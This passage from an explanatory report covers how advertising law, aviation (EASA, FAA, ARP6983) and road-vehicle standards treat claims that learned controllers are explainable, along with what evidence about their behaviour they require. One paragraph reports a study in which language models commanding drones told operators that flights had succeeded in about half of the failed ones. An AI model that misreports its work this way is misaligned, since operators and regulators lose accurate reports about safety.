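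Vague praise usually falls outside these rules. "Trusted intelligence" would be hard to test, but "evidence explaining every decision" is specific enough to check. "Interpretable" is in between, because a company could defend it under several of the definitions in use. But if the word appears beside a promise of safety, the FTC could ask whether reasonable customers would take it as support for that promise.

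In the European Union, courts or authorities can require a company to produce evidence for a factual claim, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive for claims made to consumers and the Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive for claims made to businesses. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds offences for marketing that could confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, but these do not cover claims about whether anyone can explain its decisions.

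No published case appears to have been decided on whether a learned controller was interpretable, explainable or transparent, but two cases about other properties are close. In December 2024, the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to support this. A claim that a model is interpretable is similar, because it also describes a property that customers cannot easily check. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, since the driver still had to supervise the car. A company can therefore break the law with a single word if it misleads customers about what a vehicle can do.

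Statements in research papers and interviews may not be advertising. Hasani's 2020 statement probably was not, because it described academic work and predated Liquid AI. A company that later repeated such a statement to sell a product would need evidence about that product.

### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can settle much of this by asking for specific answers in writing:

- Which part of the system do you call explainable, and does that part choose the action, check it, or only describe it?
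- Is the model that produces the explanation the same version that will run in our vehicle, or a larger model that you copied?
- If you change the stated reason and leave the camera images alone, how much does the planned path change?
- What does the rule layer assume about brakes, tyres, road surface and sensors, and how often have you found those assumptions to be wrong?
- Has anyone outside your company used the explanations to predict what the system would do in new situations, and how often were they right?
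- How often has the system crashed or needed a guard to intervene, over what distance, under which conditions, and with which software version?
- If we removed every explanation from your safety case, which of its conclusions would you have to withdraw?
- After a crash, who can obtain the logs, the recorded sensor data and the exact software, and can they run it again without your permission?

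## What regulators and standards require

An aviation authority can refuse to approve an aircraft without these answers, whereas a buyer can only ask the supplier for them. Safety authorities usually list an explanation of the system and evidence that it behaves acceptably as separate requirements. As of December 2026, most rules written specifically for learned systems are still drafts or voluntary.

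### What older software rules assumed

Aviation has long depended on readable software. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers write requirements, derive a design from them, and trace each piece of code back to the requirement it implements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes conventional design as work done "by humans for humans" that other people can explain and audit.

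*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that no detailed design connects a trained network's requirements to its code, because its behaviour comes from the training process and the weights. In a hand-written program that has to brake when the gap is short, a reviewer can point to the line that does it, but no single weight in a network implements that requirement.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks developers for new kinds of evidence, mostly about the data, the training and the tests, rather than accepting only readable models.

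### EASA's two kinds of explanation

EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance on what the agency expects to ask for. It covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.

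EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how the system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. What is suitable depends on the audience, so the agency divides explainability in two:

- Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. They need a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, for example to find causal links between inputs and outputs, or conditions in which the model performs poorly.
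- Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other users. It should help them understand the system's actions, anticipate what it will do and decide how far to trust it.

EASA moved explanations for engineers into the same group of requirements as assurance, so they count as part of checking the system. It moved explanations for pilots into human factors, which makes them part of the cockpit's design.

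### Learning assurance, step by step

Most of the evidence about behaviour comes from what EASA calls learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, works on new data and is robust. Suppose a network looks at camera images during landing and estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline. The developer would go through roughly these steps:

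1. **Requirements.** The developer states what the network must do and where. For example, its estimate may be wrong by more than 3 metres in at most 0.5 percent of images, in daylight and with at least 5 kilometres of visibility.
2. **Data.** The developer collects and labels images, and shows that they are correct, complete and representative of those conditions. The images for the final test must be independent of the training images.
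3. **Training.** The developer documents the choice of model and training method, and calculates a limit on how much worse the network could do on new images.
4. **Verification of the model.** Tests on the independent images check the network against its requirements, including in rare and extreme conditions.
5. **Implementation.** The developer transfers the network to the aircraft's computer and checks it again there, since the computer may round numbers differently.
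6. **Monitoring.** In service, the system records data so that the operator can notice declining performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

The limit in step 3 is called a generalisation bound. A simple one says that, with probability 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most

ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where ê is the error rate on n independent test images. If the network gets 20 of 10,000 images wrong and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.2 percent plus 1.2 percent, or 1.4 percent. That is too high to establish the 0.5 percent requirement. A sharper formula for rare errors gives about 0.3 percent from the same test, which is enough. However, both formulas assume independent images. At 30 images per second, 10,000 successive images cover less than six minutes of flight, and neighbouring images are nearly identical.

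Coverage is even harder to show. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the operational design domain. One suggested method divides the domain into small boxes and checks how much data each contains. Splitting six conditions, such as distance, height and visibility, into ten ranges each produces a million boxes. A test set of 10,000 images would leave at least 99 percent of them empty.

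Developers also have to decide which conditions define these domains. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that learning assurance depends on the domain definitions but that EASA gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper offers a table format for these definitions.

These steps mainly concern the network's outputs for single inputs, and a low error rate per image does not show that an aircraft steered by the network stays on the centreline. EASA keeps the conventional approach for the system as a whole, so the developer must still show that the complete system meets its requirements.

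Christensen and colleagues point out that no finite test set can establish correctness across a large range of inputs. They describe an earlier certification argument for a collision-avoidance network that, like the one discussed above, has a stored list of corrections. The argument treats the table that the network imitates as the specification, so the developer can claim to have checked every requirement even though nobody has explained how the network works.

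### What the explainability objectives ask for

EASA's objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover explainability for engineers, authorities and investigators. Under the first three, the developer identifies who needs explanations, works out what each group needs, and documents methods that meet those needs. A saliency map or a readable copy of the network might be such a method, although the experiments described earlier show that either can mislead.

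The next four objectives are closer to monitoring. The system should report its confidence in its output. It should also check whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, its outputs are within their performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. The last two objectives are to record these checks and any other data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight.

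So six of the nine objectives can be met with measurements, alarms and a recorder. For the landing network, an alarm could warn that visibility has dropped to 3 kilometres, below the 5 kilometres in its requirements. A pilot could act on that warning immediately without knowing how the network finds the runway.

Learning assurance has to come first because its requirements and tests provide the alarm's visibility limit of 5 kilometres. Without them, the system could report the visibility but not whether the network is reliable at that visibility.

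The operational explainability objectives, which follow EXP-09, cover what users see, such as whether an explanation is clear and arrives in time. None of the objectives requires that a person be able to read the controller's whole rule.

### When nobody can open the black box

EASA accepts that developers "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough to meet every objective. It therefore adds a group of requirements, called safety risk mitigation, to deal with the remaining risk. A runtime guard is one way to do this.

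EASA also limits how much harm the system could do. Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D, partly because the methods for calculating generalisation bounds are less mature.

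These limits exclude many of the controllers that people most want explained. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong instruction from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic, so a network solely responsible for such instructions would probably exceed the limit. A clear explanation of the network would not raise that limit, but EASA intends to revisit it after gaining experience with the technology.

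Issue 02 also left reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for later. Many of the controllers in the research described earlier were trained this way, so their developers could not rely on Issue 02 for guidance on that training.

### The European drafts

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. The terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis for the rules. On 10 November 2025, the agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2.

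Under the proposal, a certified system may not keep learning in operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that developers should retrain models offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented process. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. Operational explainability is meant to let operators understand the system's limitations and intervene safely.

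*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each part of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control.

The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from stored knowledge) and Level 3. At Level 3, the system has full authority to act, and a person either supervises remotely or is not involved. Comments closed on 12 August.

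At Level 3, explanations are of limited use because there may be nobody available to read them. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) explains that the draft describes an independent oversight system that monitors the AI, overrides it if necessary and alerts the operator. The draft would accept a large general-purpose language model only at level D, and only if the model could not contribute to anything worse than a slight reduction in safety.

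Their own experiments support this caution. They let language models command drones, mostly in simulation, and scored each flight from its telemetry. In 62 of the 124 failed flights, the model reported to the operator that the flight had succeeded, so a regulator that accepted these reports as evidence would have been wrong about half of the failures.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes the draft's aim as bounded, managed uncertainty instead of exhaustive proof. It also reports a proposed concession that would lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The developer would need evidence of a safety benefit, and a better explanation of the system would not be enough.

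EASA's September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific treats assurance and explainability as separate themes. It also lists questions for authorities to ask developers. The assurance questions are whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the developer chose the data, and how they verified that the model generalises. Explanations appear only in the questions about the human role, alongside alerts, override and training.

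### The industry standard and the FAA

EASA's objectives describe what a developer must achieve, and an industry standard is supposed to describe an accepted way of achieving it. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE have been writing one since 2019, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

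The first issue of the standard will be narrow. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the 2025 draft covered only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C. It required developers to derive requirements for performance and data quality from the aircraft system, and to do more work when a failure would be more serious. It left out human factors, so it did not specify what a pilot should be told.

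For some air traffic software, the 2025 draft standard allowed a higher level of criticality than EASA said it would initially accept, so a developer could follow the standard and still not qualify for approval.

The standard will not cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until a later issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for it by 30 June 2027. Developers of controllers trained this way therefore have draft guidance from EASA but no finished aviation standard to follow.

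The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses, build on existing aviation rules and rely on industry standards where it can. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it. The roadmap is a plan, so it does not require anyone to provide explanations or proofs.

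### Road vehicles and the safety case

Carmakers already follow two general safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault because the system is not good enough for the situation. The braking network described earlier could mistake a reflection for the car ahead while every component works as designed, so that error falls mainly under ISO 21448.

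ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes it as the automotive specification for AI assurance. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to manage safety from requirements and data through to monitoring in service, and to support the result with an assurance argument. A PAS, or publicly available specification, comes before a full international standard, and companies follow it voluntarily unless a contract or authority requires it.

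UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, focuses on the safety case for autonomous vehicles and other products. The developer must state why the product is acceptably safe, identify the hazards, and give evidence for each claim. The standard includes long lists of topics to help prevent omissions, and it requires an independent assessment of the case. It does not prescribe a technology or set an acceptable crash rate.

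A safety case for the braking controller might claim that the car stops for every stationary vehicle in its lane. The developer would need evidence that the brakes perform as assumed, that the image network measures gaps accurately enough, that the rule brakes early enough, and that the computer responds in time. If the rule is readable, an engineer could check each branch to support the claim that it brakes early enough. If an opaque network replaces the rule, the developer could use a formal proof or extensive tests instead. Neither approach would provide evidence about the image network or the brakes.

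UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case hold in service. Suppose the case assumes that the image network misses a stationary vehicle at most once in a million kilometres. If the fleet records five misses in its first million kilometres, the developer has to revise the argument.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building assurance arguments, to controllers trained by trial and error. It demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The paper is a research proposal, not a standard, but it covers a kind of training that the first issue of the aviation standard leaves out.

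United Nations regulations have legal force in countries that apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. The manufacturer must document the system's design for the approval authority, show through audits and tests that the system is safe, and fit a recorder that stores events such as requests for the driver to take over. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a much broader regulation for automated driving and sent it to the UN's vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests, and monitoring and reporting in service.

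These rules give authorities and investigators information about a car, but they do not require a readable controller. A recorder can show that the system issued a takeover request four seconds before a crash without showing why the network failed to brake.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight, maintenance and logs. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not require every system to explain each decision.

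Transparency in Article 13 is closer to the ISO and IEC meaning than to Lipton's. A readable decision tree sold without information about its accuracy or failures would probably breach the article, while a neural network with complete instructions and output that operators could interpret might comply.

Other articles cover behaviour. Article 9 requires risk management and testing, and Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but it excludes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply.

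Article 13 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in most cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves their regulation to separate safety laws. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency, into account when it writes aviation rules, and NPA 2025-07 is part of EASA's response. A similar provision covers road vehicles.

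Article 13 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.

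### The requirements compared

| Document | Status | What must be explained, and to whom | What must be shown about behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024 | The model's workings to engineers, authorities and investigators; its actions to users | Performance on new data, robustness and coverage of the operational design domain |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules; EASA's responses to comments pending in September 2026 | The system's limitations to operators, so that they can intervene | Performance and robustness before use, then monitoring |
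| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Separate explanations for developers and users, as in Issue 02 | Behaviour within declared limits; independent oversight where people step back |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; publication due by the end of 2026 | Explanations for crews are outside the first issue | That a fixed, supervised model meets requirements derived from the aircraft system |
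| FAA roadmap | Published plan, 2024 | Sets no requirement | Sets no requirement, but plans for assurance in stages |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | The safety argument, to those who assess it | That the AI's errors do not create unacceptable risk in the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 | The safety case, to an independent assessor | Evidence for each safety claim, with measurements in service |
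| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 where countries apply it | The design to the approval authority; recorded events to investigators | Safe lane keeping and handover, through audits and tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Law; the dates for high-risk duties are the subject of a proposed postponement | Output, limitations and risks, to the deployer | Accuracy and robustness, under Article 15 |

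The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules than EASA's. In Halldale's article, it argues that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. EASA lets a developer compensate for limited understanding with mitigation and lower criticality. If authorities adopted the pilots' position and read "understand" strictly, they could reject a network like the antibiotic-dosing one, even with a proof that it stays within its limit. If they accepted tracking alone, a good flight recorder might be enough.
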